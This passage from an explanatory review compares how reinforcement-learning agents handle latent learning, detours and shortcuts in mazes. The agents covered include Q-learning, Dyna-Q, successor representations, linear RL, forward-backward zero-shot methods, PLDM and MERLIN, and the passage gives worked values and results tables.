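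Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, confirmed this in a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid. Their agents explored for 25,000 steps without reward. The researchers then placed them directly on the rewarded square twenty times, so the agents learned its value without walking there. Over 500 simulations, the typical agent with a successor representation immediately had values that pointed along the shortest path from the start. An agent with cached values did not, even though it could look one step ahead.

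An agent can pass a latent-learning test without planning at the moment of choice. An agent with a successor representation does this by multiplying its stored forecasts of how often it will visit each state by the reward there, then adding up the results. This involves no search and takes little more computation than looking up a cached value. Engineers have trained deep networks to store forecasts of this kind.

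However, the way the agent explored can reveal that it is not a planner. Suppose that during exploration it turned back from A nine times in ten, but continued towards G nine times in ten from B and from C. Its ratings at S would then be 0.58 for A and 0.77 for B, and it would take the long route to the food. A planner that had seen the same corridors would still take the short route. Latent-learning experiments could therefore control how agents explore, not just how long. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies the idea to latent learning itself.

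### Forecasts that contain old habits

The same weakness appears after rewarded training. An experimenter can add a side room, D, that opens off B, and train the agent from several starting points until it always takes the shortest way to G. The agent then always goes from B to C, so its forecast of visits to D from B falls to zero. Next, the experimenter puts the agent in D and lets it find a reward of 10 there.

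A planner values entering D from B at 10 and turning from S towards B at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it heads for D. The agent with the successor representation has learned that D is worth 10, but it multiplies that 10 by the number of visits to D it predicts, which is zero. It still values B at 0.81 and A at 0.90, so it goes to G for a reward of 1.

Russek and colleagues built a larger version of this test, which they called policy revaluation. Their agents first ran twenty trials from two starting points to a reward of 10. The experimenters then placed a reward of 20 elsewhere and put the agents directly on it to show them it was there. Agents with a successor representation kept heading for the smaller reward.

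Replay can correct the forecast. Russek and colleagues combined Dyna with the successor representation in an agent that stores a forecast for each action in each place. Between decisions, the agent replays remembered steps and updates its forecasts as if each step had been followed by the best action under the current rewards, rather than the action it actually took next. After 10,000 replayed steps, the agent went to the larger reward. Ten steps were too few for that, but they were enough for the latent-learning task, where the original forecast was already adequate. Dyna-Q passed every test with 10,000 replayed steps and none with ten.

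Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, took another approach. They changed the problem slightly to make it easier to solve. The agent has a default policy, such as choosing evenly among the open corridors, and pays a cost for departing from it. What it maximises at each step is

reward − λ × KL(π‖πᵈ)

where π is the agent's policy, πᵈ is the default, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant λ sets how much departures cost. As λ approaches zero the agent chooses as an ordinary planner would, and as λ grows very large it simply follows the default.

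The advantage is that the hard part of planning disappears. In ordinary planning the best choice now depends on the best choice at the next place, and so on, which is why value iteration needs repeated passes. With Piray and Daw's cost, and λ set to 1, the values obey

exp(v(s)) = exp(r(s)) × average of exp(v(s′)) over the neighbouring places

where the average follows the default policy. This equation is linear in exp(v), so the agent can solve it for all places at once with a stored matrix, the default representation. Like the successor representation, the matrix records how closely places are connected. But it depends on the default policy and not on the route the agent has lately been taking, so it remains useful when the goal moves.

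Piray and Daw's learner uses a cost for each place in the maze instead of the discount that the other learners use. With their settings, a cost of 1 per place and a reward of 5 at the goal, v(A) = 3.35 and v(B) = 1.86 in the five-place maze (without the side room). The agent picks each direction with probability proportional to exp(v), so it turns towards A 82% of the time. Its departure cost at that junction is 0.22, compared with 0.69 if it always turned towards A.

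In a 10-by-10 maze with twenty blocked squares, Piray and Daw found that this method gave the shortest path between every pair of places. It also solved a policy-revaluation task. But their simulation of "latent learning" reproduces a different experiment, by Tolman and Gleitman, in which rats foraged in a maze with food in two end-boxes and then received a shock in one of them. That experiment tests whether an agent responds when a known reward loses its value, so it provides little evidence about learning without reward.

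With this method, long training produces a soft habit if the default policy drifts towards what the agent usually does. Piray and Daw trained an agent 1,000 times to reach a goal in one of four rooms. The habit helped when the goal moved within that room, but when the goal moved to another room, the agent tended to enter the old room first. The method also relies on actions reliably leading where the agent intends, and it can badly overestimate how well the agent will do where they don't.

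### A block on the familiar route

Now suppose we return to the trained agents, remove the side room and block the corridor between A and G, so that only one connection has changed. A planner that has recorded the block finds that A is a dead end, and that the best plan from A is to go back through S and round by B. At S, turning towards B is still worth 0.81. Turning towards A adds two steps and is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.66, so the planner turns towards B.

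The Q-learner goes to A as usual and tries to enter G. It stays at A and gets no reward, but its stored value for entering G falls only from 1 to 0.95, because the update rule counts the value of being at A, which is still high because entering G has a high stored value. Each further attempt multiplies the value by 0.95. After four attempts it is 0.8145, still just above the 0.81 for going back to S. After the fifth it is 0.774, and a greedy agent, which always takes the highest-valued action, goes back to S.

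Back at S, the agent still values A at 0.90 and B at 0.81. It has learned that the last step fails, but it has not yet updated the value of the turn that led there. It walks to A twice more and hits the barrier a sixth time before it turns towards B.

An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent reached G would count this as a success. The informative measurement is the agent's first choice at S after meeting the barrier. The number of times it tried the barrier is also worth reporting.

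The successor representation passes the latent-learning test but fails here. Suppose the agent learned a forecast for each action during random exploration, then meets the barrier while standing at A. It updates its forecast for trying to enter G from A. Its forecast for turning towards A at S, which is stored separately, does not change, so its ratings at S remain 0.71 and 0.58 and it heads for the barrier.

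This small maze is slightly too easy for an agent that stores one forecast per place and looks one step ahead. From S, the agent uses the forecast for A, which it has just corrected. It would fail only if the block were at least two steps from the junction. In Russek and colleagues' simulated detour, the block was much further away. They trained agents to reach a reward, added a wall, and placed the agents next to the wall forty times, so that they learned about it only there. The agents with a successor representation corrected the forecast beside the wall but not the forecasts along the way to it, so they still headed for the wall from the start.

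Russek and colleagues reran the tasks their agents failed under a wide range of parameter settings and found none that turned a failure into a pass. But failure on the detour task depends on how the agent learns about the barrier. In most animal experiments, the animal discovers the barrier by running to it from the starting point. An agent with a successor representation that learns this way can correct its predictions along the route. Russek and colleagues therefore argue that many published detour tasks could be solved without planning.

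An agent that uses the successor representation can handle the detour if it also records single steps and recomputes M from them before each choice. For random wandering with A–G blocked, this gives ratings of 0.30 for A and 0.44 for B, so the agent turns towards B. Russek and colleagues' simulated agent of this type solved the detour but failed the policy-revaluation task, because its forecasts assumed it would keep its old habits. An agent with ample replay solved both tasks. In the five-place maze, replay would eventually bring both Dyna-Q and the successor representation to the planner's ratings of 0.66 and 0.81.

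Linear reinforcement learning also has to correct its matrix, because the old one still contains the open corridor. Piray and Daw do this with little computation by using a standard matrix identity, which gives the new matrix as the old one plus a correction. The size of the calculation depends on how many places have had their exits changed. Here only A has, so the correction is about as simple as it can be. The agent then turns towards B 93% of the time. The same identity would update a successor representation, but Piray and Daw note that this is not enough for replanning, because the forecast would still be based on the policy from before the block.

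Sutton's blocking maze resembles a detour test, but the learner must also discover a path that was not open before. A short path to the goal was open for 1,000 steps, then Sutton closed it and opened a longer one at the same moment. Both versions of Dyna-Q, replaying ten imagined steps for every real step, reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. An older version of Dyna, which stored a policy separately from its values, earned almost no further reward in the 2,000 steps after the change, although it also had a model and replayed from it at the same rate.

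The longer path had been closed until then, so the agents could not have found it by planning over known connections. The 800 steps include the time they took to discover it, so the result is weak evidence of how fast Dyna-Q replans when it already knows the alternative. Tolman and Honzik's rats, by contrast, had walked all three of their paths before the block appeared.

### A new corridor from S to G

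Finally, the shortcut task restores the corridor from A to G and opens a direct corridor from S to G. Taking the direct corridor is worth 1, while turning towards A is worth 0.90. None of the learners described so far has any basis for predicting this.

*A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* describes distance in a graph map as the number of links between two places, so S and G are two links apart by way of A. This link count doesn't indicate a third route. A planner with only a graph map therefore keeps using A until it sees that the new corridor reaches G. It then switches to the corridor immediately, because that single observation adds the link to its map and its next calculation uses it.

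Q-learning changes much more slowly. If the agent happens to take the new corridor and reaches G, the stored value of that action rises from 0 to 0.5, and the agent goes back to using A. Further accidental crossings raise the value to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, so it exceeds A's only after the fourth crossing. A successor representation trained by experience alone, with the same learning rate, also needs four crossings. With ample replay, either learner can switch after one. Linear reinforcement learning can add the link to its matrix after one observation, and would then take the new corridor 78% of the time.

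Planning can keep the agent from making that first observation, as Sutton's shortcut maze shows. For 3,000 steps only a long path led to the goal, and then Sutton opened a shorter one while leaving the long one intact. Ordinary Dyna-Q never switched, because its record still contained a barrier where the gap now was, and every replayed step reinforced the old route. According to the textbook excerpt in *Worksheet 9*, occasional random moves do not help much, because the agent would need a long run of them in the right direction.

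The version that found the shortcut, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to the reward in the update rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + ε√n + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action for real, and ε sets the size of the bonus. An action becomes more attractive the longer the agent leaves it untried. Sutton also let the agent simulate actions it had never tried, assuming they would give no reward and leave it in the same state.

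In the five-place maze, this assumption makes the untried corridor at S worth 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 plus the bonus. With ε at 0.01, the total passes 0.90 after about 81 steps, if we ignore the small bonuses on the usual route. The agent then tries the corridor and discovers the link. But the route through B also starts at 0.81 and collects a bonus for each of its three corridors, so the agent will take that route much sooner, even though nothing there has changed. Sutton observed this kind of loss of reward in Dyna-Q+, which earned reward at a slightly lower rate than ordinary Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened. In a maze that never changed, Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse.

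Dyna-Q+ finds the shortcut by retrying actions it hasn't taken for a long time, throughout the maze. It would try a new corridor that pointed away from the goal just as readily. Success in Sutton's maze is therefore evidence of exploration and does not show that the agent inferred where the corridor led.

An agent needs distances and directions to make that inference. Suppose A is 8 metres north of S, and G is 6 metres east of A. An agent that keeps track of its own movements can add the two displacements and place G 6 metres east and 8 metres north of S. The straight-line distance from S to G is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres, compared with 14 metres through A, and the direction is about 37 degrees east of north. If a corridor opens at S in that direction, an agent with a metric map can reasonably guess that it leads to G.

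The agent is still guessing that the corridor reaches G. If the corridor is a dead end that takes one step to enter and one to leave, the agent will be back at S with an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.73. If p is the probability that the corridor reaches G, trying it is worth p + (1 − p) × 0.73, which beats the certain 0.90 only when p is above about 0.63. An agent with an excellent metric map may therefore sensibly ignore a new corridor if it has only one run. If it expects many more runs, it has more to gain from finding out where the corridor leads and should try it at a lower p.

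Vector navigation is simpler than planning on a metric map. The agent subtracts its own position from the goal's and moves in the available direction closest to the result. It can pass a latent-learning test if it recorded the position of G while exploring. In *Hippocampal Model of Rat Spatial Abilities Using Temporal Difference Learning*, Foster, Morris and Dayan modelled a water maze, a pool in which rats swim to a platform, including a version where the platform moves. After a few days of training, rats learn each new place in one trial. An agent with coordinates could do the same by replacing one stored position, whereas an agent with cached values would have to relearn them across the pool.

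In the five-place maze, with the corridor to B running due east from S, a vector navigator turns towards A because A is 37 degrees off the direction of the goal and B is 53 degrees off. When the direct corridor opens, the navigator takes it immediately. But if A–G is blocked, it arrives at A with the goal 6 metres to the east and the only open corridor leading south. It cannot work out that going back would help, and if returned to S it will choose A again. To handle detours too, it needs to know which places are connected as well as their coordinates.

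The predictions below cover the first choice at S in each task. Figures in brackets are ratings for turning towards A and towards B, in that order. In the detour task, the agent has met the barrier at A but has not yet walked the route from S again. In the shortcut task, it has not yet seen where the new corridor leads. The successor-representation learner without replay has explored at random and stores a forecast for each action.

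| Learner | Latent learning: food appears in G | Detour: A–G blocked | Shortcut: S–G opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No preference (0, 0) | A (0.90, 0.81) | A; switches after four chance crossings |
| Planner with a graph map | A (0.90, 0.81) | B (0.66, 0.81) | A; switches after observing the link once |
| Dyna-Q, too little replay | No preference (0, 0) | A (0.90, 0.81) | A; switches after several crossings |
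| Dyna-Q, ample replay | A (0.90, 0.81) | B (0.66, 0.81) | A; an exploration bonus eventually sends it to look |
| Successor representation, no replay | A (0.71, 0.58) | A (0.71, 0.58) | A; switches after four crossings |
| Successor representation, ample replay | A (0.90, 0.81) | B (0.66, 0.81) | A; switches after observing the link once |
| Linear reinforcement learning | A, 82% of the time | B, 93% of the time | A, 82% of the time; takes the new corridor 78% of the time once observed |
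| Vector navigation | A, the closer direction | A; gets stuck at the barrier | The new corridor |
| Planner with a metric map | A (0.90, 0.81) | B (0.66, 0.81) | The new corridor, if it seems likely enough to reach G |

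## Can an agent explore without reward and then head for a goal?

In the five-place maze, the Q-learner learned nothing from unrewarded exploration, because its stored values started at zero and stayed there. A neural network starts with random weights, so its values change while it explores an empty maze, but they only shrink, because with every reward at zero, the Q-learning rule moves each value towards 0.9 times the best value at the next place. After enough repetitions, the network's values for all actions are about zero, and it can output these values without storing anything about where the corridors lead.

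Policy-gradient methods, another large family of model-free learners, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, the weights θ change after each run by

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

for every action a that the agent took in a state s. G is the total reward of the run, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. If G is zero, the weights stay exactly as they were. Many versions first subtract a prediction of the reward from G, but in an empty maze that prediction soon settles at zero too.

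So neither kind of network can pass Blodgett's test using only its weights. It needs some other trace of the exploration, such as the recorded steps that Dyna-Q replays or a memory acquired through meta-training. The training program can also create rewards by treating a place the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal and rewarding the steps that led there. A network that takes the goal as an extra input can learn this way to reach many places before the experimenter chooses one as the goal.

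### What counts as a pass

The clearest evidence of latent learning is an agent's success on its first run after it knows about the goal, compared with that of an agent that never explored the maze. By later runs, both agents have also learned from reward. Tolman and Honzik's rats had to find the food before any run could test latent learning, but an experimenter can give a program a picture of the goal or its coordinates, so even its first run can be used as a test.

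Training the control agent in a different maze matters even more when the agent must learn to move a body. A simulated four-legged robot cannot walk without training, so an untrained one would fail in any maze.

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* makes an even closer comparison between two simulated agents. Both explore the same environment and come across a wall before they discover a reward, but only one stores the wall's position at the time. Once they know where the reward is, that agent can work out how to get there from behind the wall, while the other has to find the wall again.

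### Exploration that ends where the food will be

A deep successor representation uses neural networks in place of a table of forecasts. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng built an agent with one network per action, which forecasts the maze features the agent will encounter. A separate layer of weights learns how much reward each feature brings. The agent combines the forecasts and weights to rate each action, as it would with a table.

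The researchers wanted to know whether the way an agent explores affects what it learns, as it seems to in rats. Karn and Porter (1946) let some rats explore a maze until they reached the empty place where food would later be, and removed others from wherever they were when the time was up. The first group later learned the maze faster, but the second still did better than rats that hadn't explored it. Sutherland and Linggard (1982) put rats on a platform in a pool, either where the escape platform would later be or somewhere else. Rats that had been put in the wrong place were at first slower to find the platform than rats that had never been in the pool, but soon overtook them.

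Menezes and colleagues reproduced these conditions in an open 10-by-10 grid, with 50 trials without reward followed by 50 with a reward at the goal:

| Condition | Exploration before the reward |
|---|---|
| Targeted | Each trial ends when the agent reaches the future goal |
| Continuous (random) | The agent uses all the time allowed and starts from several places |
| Mistargeted (misdirected) | Each trial ends at a different place |
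| None | The agent starts with the rewarded trials |

All three groups that had explored learned to reach the goal faster than the group that had not, and the targeted group learned fastest. When the agents saw the grid as images, the mistargeted group did worst of the four groups in the first few rewarded trials, much like Sutherland and Linggard's rats. Extra practice cannot explain the targeted group's lead, because its exploration trials could end early and the continuous group's always ran to full length.

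The forecasts explain this result because they depend on how the agent has been behaving. After targeted exploration, they already resembled those of an agent that had trained with reward, especially near the goal. To check this, the researchers combined each group's forecasts with a reward of 1 at the goal. At places far from the goal, the targeted agents had higher values than the continuous agents, so their values were a better guide to which way to go from there. Mistargeted agents had similar forecasts, but centred on the wrong place.

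A control experiment supports this explanation. Menezes and colleagues gave the same exploration to a deep version of Dyna, which replays single remembered steps and stores no long-range forecast. This agent did not show the same differences between the kinds of exploration.

However, part of the targeted group's advantage may come from how it was trained. To imitate the time that rats spend shut in the goal box, the program repeatedly replayed a step from the goal to itself, which raised the forecast of being at the goal from everywhere in the maze. The continuous group did not get these extra steps. When the researchers removed them in a copy of Tolman's fourteen-junction maze, learning became slower and less stable, but agents that had explored still improved earlier than those that had not.

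The same detail may explain why Tolman and Honzik's never-rewarded rats improved slightly. The simulated agents also drifted towards the empty goal during targeted exploration. Menezes and colleagues think this happened because the learned reward weights were close to zero but not exactly zero, and a strong prediction of being at the goal magnified this small error. If so, an agent can improve slightly without any hidden reward, although a small error in the other direction would presumably have pushed it away from the goal.

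One-way doors have a similar effect to a well-placed end point. Blodgett and Tolman used them to stop rats from retracing their steps. With a limit of 500 steps per trial, simulated agents that explored the fourteen-junction maze with doors could later master it without them. Agents that never had doors failed to master it, whether or not they had explored. The doors had forced the agents to move forwards, so they learned to forecast places further along the maze.

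These results concern the speed of learning over many rewarded trials, which is weaker evidence than an immediate run to the goal. Some of the early advantage could come from better searching. An agent that has explored an empty maze rates all actions about equally, so it will search evenly if it chooses actions in proportion to their ratings, whereas an untrained network may have strong random preferences that lead it to a dead end. Experimenters can avoid both problems by choosing the goal at random after exploration ends and telling the agent where the goal is.

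In *Phasor Agents*, Trappe (2026) built agents from networks of coupled oscillators, and their latent learning also comes from replay. Trappe measured success at the moment the reward appeared and reports that the agents were competent immediately after exploring without reward. In a separate test on 25 small mazes, offline replay raised success from 43.0% to 88.5% for runs that began in the part of the maze where training runs had started. Trappe treats Dyna-Q as the upper bound in that test.

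### Preparing for any goal in advance

An ordinary successor representation holds a single forecast, for a single way of behaving. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning forecasts for all the goals that an agent might later have. Their forward-backward representation assigns every possible task a code, z, which is a list of d numbers, and the agent has a policy for each code. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z, its expected discounted visits to place x are approximately

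M(s, a, x, z) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x) × ρ(x)

F and B are neural networks that each produce d numbers, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. F summarises where the agent is heading, and B summarises the ways of getting to a place. ρ(x) is the share of the training data that comes from x. The policy for z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

When the experimenter reveals a reward, r, the agent works out its code:

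z = average of r(x) × B(x) over the places in the training data

The agent then follows the policy for that code, and the networks do not change. For a single goal, the code is B(goal). The experimenter can also subtract the codes of places the agent should avoid.

This works because substituting the factorised forecast into the successor representation's sum of forecasts times rewards gives F(s, a, z) times the average of r(x) × B(x), and that average is the code z for r. So if the agent follows the policy for z, F(s, a, z) · z is the true value of each action under that policy. A policy that always takes the action with the highest true value under that same policy is optimal.

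If its networks were exact, the agent in the five-place maze would rate the turns towards A and B at 0.90 and 0.81, as a planner does. This would hold even if the agent had kept turning back from A while exploring, a habit that misled the ordinary successor representation.

Training needs only a record of steps. The program picks a code at random and updates the forecasts after each recorded step, assuming that the next action will follow the policy for that code. In effect, the agent prepares for many imaginary tasks. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the approach "pseudo reward-free" because it needs these task codes during training. It still fits the definition of latent learning, since the exploration brings no reward and nothing marks the future goal. But the agent does most of its route-finding before anyone names a goal, and it does no planning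 afterwards.

Researchers call this problem zero-shot reinforcement learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as a problem in which an agent learns from recorded steps that contain no rewards, and must then produce a policy for a newly revealed reward without further planning or learning.

The main limitation is the size of d. For Touati and Ollivier's solution to be exact, d must be about as large as the number of state-action pairs, which is 400 in a 10-by-10 grid with four actions and infinite in a continuous space. With a smaller d, the agent ignores any part of the reward that B does not capture. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that for any smaller d there are rewards whose values the agent will get arbitrarily wrong.

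An agent may need far fewer numbers to reach places in a maze than to handle arbitrary rewards. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, give the example of a ring of places in which the agent can step left or right. The sine and cosine of each place's angle are enough for the agent to reach any place by the shortest route, however many places there are.

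Success depends on which numbers the agent forecasts. In a simulated maze with 20 goals, agents that forecast their future coordinates failed. Their coordinates recorded their position accurately, but the agents could not use them to reach goals because a weighted sum of forecast coordinates can only favor going as far as possible in some direction, not stopping at a place in the middle.

Touati and colleagues compared the forward-backward method with ten others on 13 tasks, including walking and running as well as the maze. They measured the methods against an ordinary reinforcement learner trained on the same recordings with each task's rewards added. The forward-backward agents achieved 81% of its score on average, and 85% with the best set of recordings. The next best method achieved 74%. Outside the maze, the agents learned about each new task from 10,000 examples of rewards, which is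 more information than a rat gets from eating once.

### Recent scores in harder mazes

Zheng and colleagues doubt that forward-backward training reliably finds the right solution. The forecasts and policies depend on each other, so each keeps changing as the other improves. In a problem with only three states, the method still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps.

Their simpler version, one-step FB, learns a single forecast for the behaviour that produced the recordings and then picks the best action according to that forecast. Its errors in the three-state problem became negligible within 40,000 steps. But its forecast again depends on how the agent explored, as the ordinary successor representation does.

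Zheng and colleagues also tested seven methods in mazes where the agent is a simulated four-legged robot. One of the competitors, HILP, learns a space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and trains a policy to move in any direction in that space. This is a form of vector navigation, but walls matter to it because they make the distance longer. Another, ICVF, also learns a kind of distance to each goal. The scores are average success rates over five goals, without any training on those goals:

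| Method | Large maze | Maze with teleporters |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 34% | 19% |
| One-step FB | 30% | 11% |
| Forward-backward | 25% | 16% |
| ICVF | 23% | 29% |

The other three methods scored between 9% and 21% in the large maze and between 3% and 16% in the one with teleporters. Even the best method failed about two times in three in the large maze. The scores do not separate knowledge of the maze from skill at walking, because a robot that knows the way but falls over counts as a failure, so they are poor evidence that the agents failed to learn the layout.

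### Planning with a model learned from recordings

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dot that moves around a picture as the agent, so movement is trivial. It compares HILP and four goal-conditioned methods, which learn from pretend goals, with a planner called PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model).

PLDM has two networks. An encoder turns a picture of the maze into a list of numbers, and a predictor takes that list and an action and estimates the list for the next picture. Training makes the predicted list match the encoder's list for the actual next picture. The lists would also match if the networks gave every picture the same one, so extra terms in the training objective keep the lists varied.

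The networks learn nothing about goals during training. At test time, the planner encodes a picture of the goal and looks for a series of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on, that minimises

cost = sum over future steps of the distance between the predicted list and the goal's list

PLDM carries out the first part of its plan, checks where it has ended up and plans again. The researchers made the dot flee from something just by reversing the sign of the cost. With no further training, PLDM avoided a pursuer better than HILP did.

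The first maze had two rooms joined by a door. All methods trained on three million recorded steps and then had to reach a goal in the other room within 200 steps. In one version of the data, about a third of the recorded runs went through the door, and in another none did.

| Method | Good recordings | No run through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL (goal-conditioned) | 96% | 26% |
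| GCIQL (goal-conditioned) | 94% | 22% |
| CRL (goal-conditioned) | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC (goal-conditioned) | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM | 80% | 34% |

With good recordings, every method could head for a newly named goal most of the time, though the planner was the worst. When no recorded run went through the door, the goal-conditioned methods did less well. They take their pretend goals from the same run as the starting point, so they had never practised reaching a goal in the other room. HILP was unaffected. This second test requires more than latent learning, because the agent has to make a crossing it has never experienced.

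Other kinds of poor data had similar effects. Crossing the maze from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps. When each recording lasted only 16 steps, the goal-conditioned methods failed, but HILP and PLDM could still combine what they had learned from separate runs. Those two also did best with recordings of a dot that moved at random and rarely got far from its starting point. PLDM needed the least data, and HILP needed much more. After training on only a few thousand steps, PLDM reached the goal almost half the time.

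This gives a practical reason to vary the recordings in a test of latent learning. If the recordings contain long, purposeful runs between many pairs of places, an agent may succeed by repeating parts of those runs. With only short or aimless runs, the agent has to put the route together itself.

Sobal and colleagues then trained agents on between 5 and 40 wall layouts of a 4-by-4 grid maze and tested them on layouts they had never seen. PLDM was the only method that reliably succeeded, even after training on just five layouts. The other methods did worse as the new layouts became less like the training layouts. They could navigate this kind of maze, since every method reached the goal at least 97% of the time in a single fixed layout.

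PLDM had learned how the dot moves and how walls affect it, and could apply this to walls it saw for the first time. This is not latent learning of the new layouts, because the agents saw each maze from above, walls included, and had no chance to explore it before the test. Tolman's rats had to learn their maze's layout by walking through it, without ever seeing it from above.

Planning is also slow. PLDM took 13.4 seconds for a 200-step run, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL, which gets its next action from a trained policy. Sobal and colleagues suggest using the planner to train such a policy where speed matters, but the resulting agent would again rely on responses stored during training.

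## Do agents remember what they passed on the way to something else?

An agent in training is usually earning a reward for one thing while it passes others that may matter later. Thirsty rats were in a similar position when they pressed a lever for salty water before they had any need of salt. Maze experiments with food or water that the rats did not yet want gave conflicting results. For artificial agents, the results depend largely on whether the agent stores what it has seen in its weights or in a memory that it can consult during the episode.

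### Two objects in a T-maze

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, gave such a test to MERLIN, a DeepMind agent built for surroundings it can see only in part. Each episode had three phases. The agent first had to collect four apples, worth 1 point each, in a T-shaped maze. A room at the end of each arm held a randomly chosen object, which the agent could see from inside the room but not collect. It then gathered more apples along a corridor, which put some time between seeing the objects and needing to remember them. Finally, the program returned it to the T-maze, where a glass box now displayed one of the two objects. Closed doors hid both rooms, and the agent could open only one. It gained 10 points for collecting the object shown in the box and lost 3 for collecting the other.

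Guessing earns 3.5 points on average, so an agent that doesn't remember the objects should still pick a door. Two comparison agents did no better than guessing, while MERLIN learned to pick the right door. The objects changed from episode to episode, so no agent could have stored the answer in its weights.

The comparison agents had memories too. One had a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations forward from step to step. The other also had an external memory, a table to which it added a row at every step. But reward alone determined what these agents learned to store. To save computation, their policy-gradient training traced the causes of each reward back over only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. Crossing the corridor took longer than that, so the reward at the end could not reinforce storing an object at the beginning. On several other tasks, Wayne and colleagues made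 this window ten times as long, which helped the agent with the external memory on some of them, but never enough to match MERLIN.

MERLIN stores what it sees whether or not a reward follows. A part of it called the memory-based predictor compresses each observation, roughly 10,000 numbers, into a code of 200 numbers and writes the code to memory. Training reduces a weighted sum of three terms:

error in reconstructing the observation + error in predicting future reward + KL(q‖p)

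Here p is the predictor's prediction of the next code before the observation arrives, and q is its estimate afterwards. The last term is small when the prediction was good, so the predictor has to learn what usually follows what. Each row of the memory also holds a fading sum of the codes that came after it, similar to a successor representation of a single stretch of experience. A separate network chooses the actions. It can read the memory, but training it does not change what the predictor stores.

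Wayne and colleagues also looked at what MERLIN read from its memory at the start of the last phase. The action network read most strongly from a row dating from the first phase, when the agent was approaching the object that the box now displayed. A simple classifier could identify which arm held the object almost perfectly from the predictor's memory reads. The researchers excluded episodes in which the agent never reached the goal, so this accuracy applies only to successful runs. Still, given these reads, the agent's choices are hard to explain without a record of the first phase.

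But MERLIN had learned through reward to use such records. Before the test, it had gone through all three phases in a great many training episodes, and each time the 10 points encouraged it to look up where the displayed object had been. Blodgett's rats had no earlier experience of mazes where food appeared later. Reward also influenced what MERLIN stored, because its codes had to predict future reward as well as reconstruct the scene. MERLIN did worse on a set of other tasks when Wayne and colleagues removed the reward prediction.

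MERLIN's latent learning took place within an episode, after rewarded practice had prepared the agent for it. A stricter test would leave the last phase out of training. The agent could first learn what the glass box means in mazes where it can see both objects from the start. It would then encounter closed doors for the first time in the test, before it had been rewarded for remembering what was behind them.

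### One experience, many possible questions

MERLIN could consult a record of the current episode. *Latent learning: episodic memory complements parametric learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that had to rely on what their weights retained from earlier episodes.

They write x for what a network has observed, t for a task cue, and f(x, t) for the correct response. In a maze, x contains the maze's name and what the agent has seen and done there, t names the object to find, and f(x, t) is the best next step. During training, the network receives all three together. But the same observations could also serve other tasks. An agent that walked to a blue pyramid may have passed a red sphere, so a record of the walk could guide it to the sphere. Finding the sphere is a latent task, t′.

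Lampinen and colleagues predict that if the network has learned to do tasks like t′ from other examples, it will do t′ correctly when x is in its input. They also predict that training on x with the original cue t will not generally enable the network to do t′ later, when x is no longer in the input. They illustrate this with a network trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question of whom Plato taught.

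| Question at test | Sentence in the context | Sentence only in past training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

Three of the four cells show that the network has the fact and can reverse a statement. Only the last one tests latent learning.

This could happen in an agent that stores a separate value for each goal, Q(s, a, g), because a walk to the pyramid updates the values for the pyramid and leaves those for the sphere unchanged. A neural network shares its weights among goals, so some of the update may carry over, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that networks often generalise well. If every object in a maze lay to the left of the entrance, a network would presumably learn to turn left for a new one too. Their claim is about facts that can't be inferred from such regularities.

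### Passing an object in a gridworld

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues placed 20 objects in each of a fixed set of mazes made of small rooms. They trained the agent to find 15 of the objects in each maze but never the other five, although it passed them many times. The five differed from maze to maze, so the agent had practised finding every kind of object in at least one maze. It could see only two squares in each direction.

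The researchers trained one agent by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, in which a network learns to predict the next step of the best route.

| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes in training | 3,072, some far more common than others | 100, equally common |
| Size of each maze | 7 by 7 rooms | 5 by 5 rooms |
| What the agent sees | An image | A grid of text characters |
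| Targets per episode | Five in a row | One |

In the reinforcement-learning version, about 12% of episodes used the most common maze and about one in 26,000 used the rarest. The test used held-out objects in the common mazes, where the agent had the most chances to store their positions.

Both agents could reach their usual targets from new starting points, but did much worse with the held-out objects. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the successes they did have with these objects to searching, since an agent wandering through a maze will sometimes come across the right object. Some may also have come from following a trained route that happened to pass the object. In the five-place maze, an agent that has only ever gone from S through A to G will find an object at A even if it ignores the instruction. A stricter test would use starting points from which no practised route leads past the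 held-out object.

The researchers then gave the agents what they call oracle retrieval. Before each run, in both training and testing, the program found earlier episodes with useful information and placed them in the agent's context, usually with some irrelevant ones. Success on the held-out objects rose significantly in both versions but remained far below success on the trained targets.

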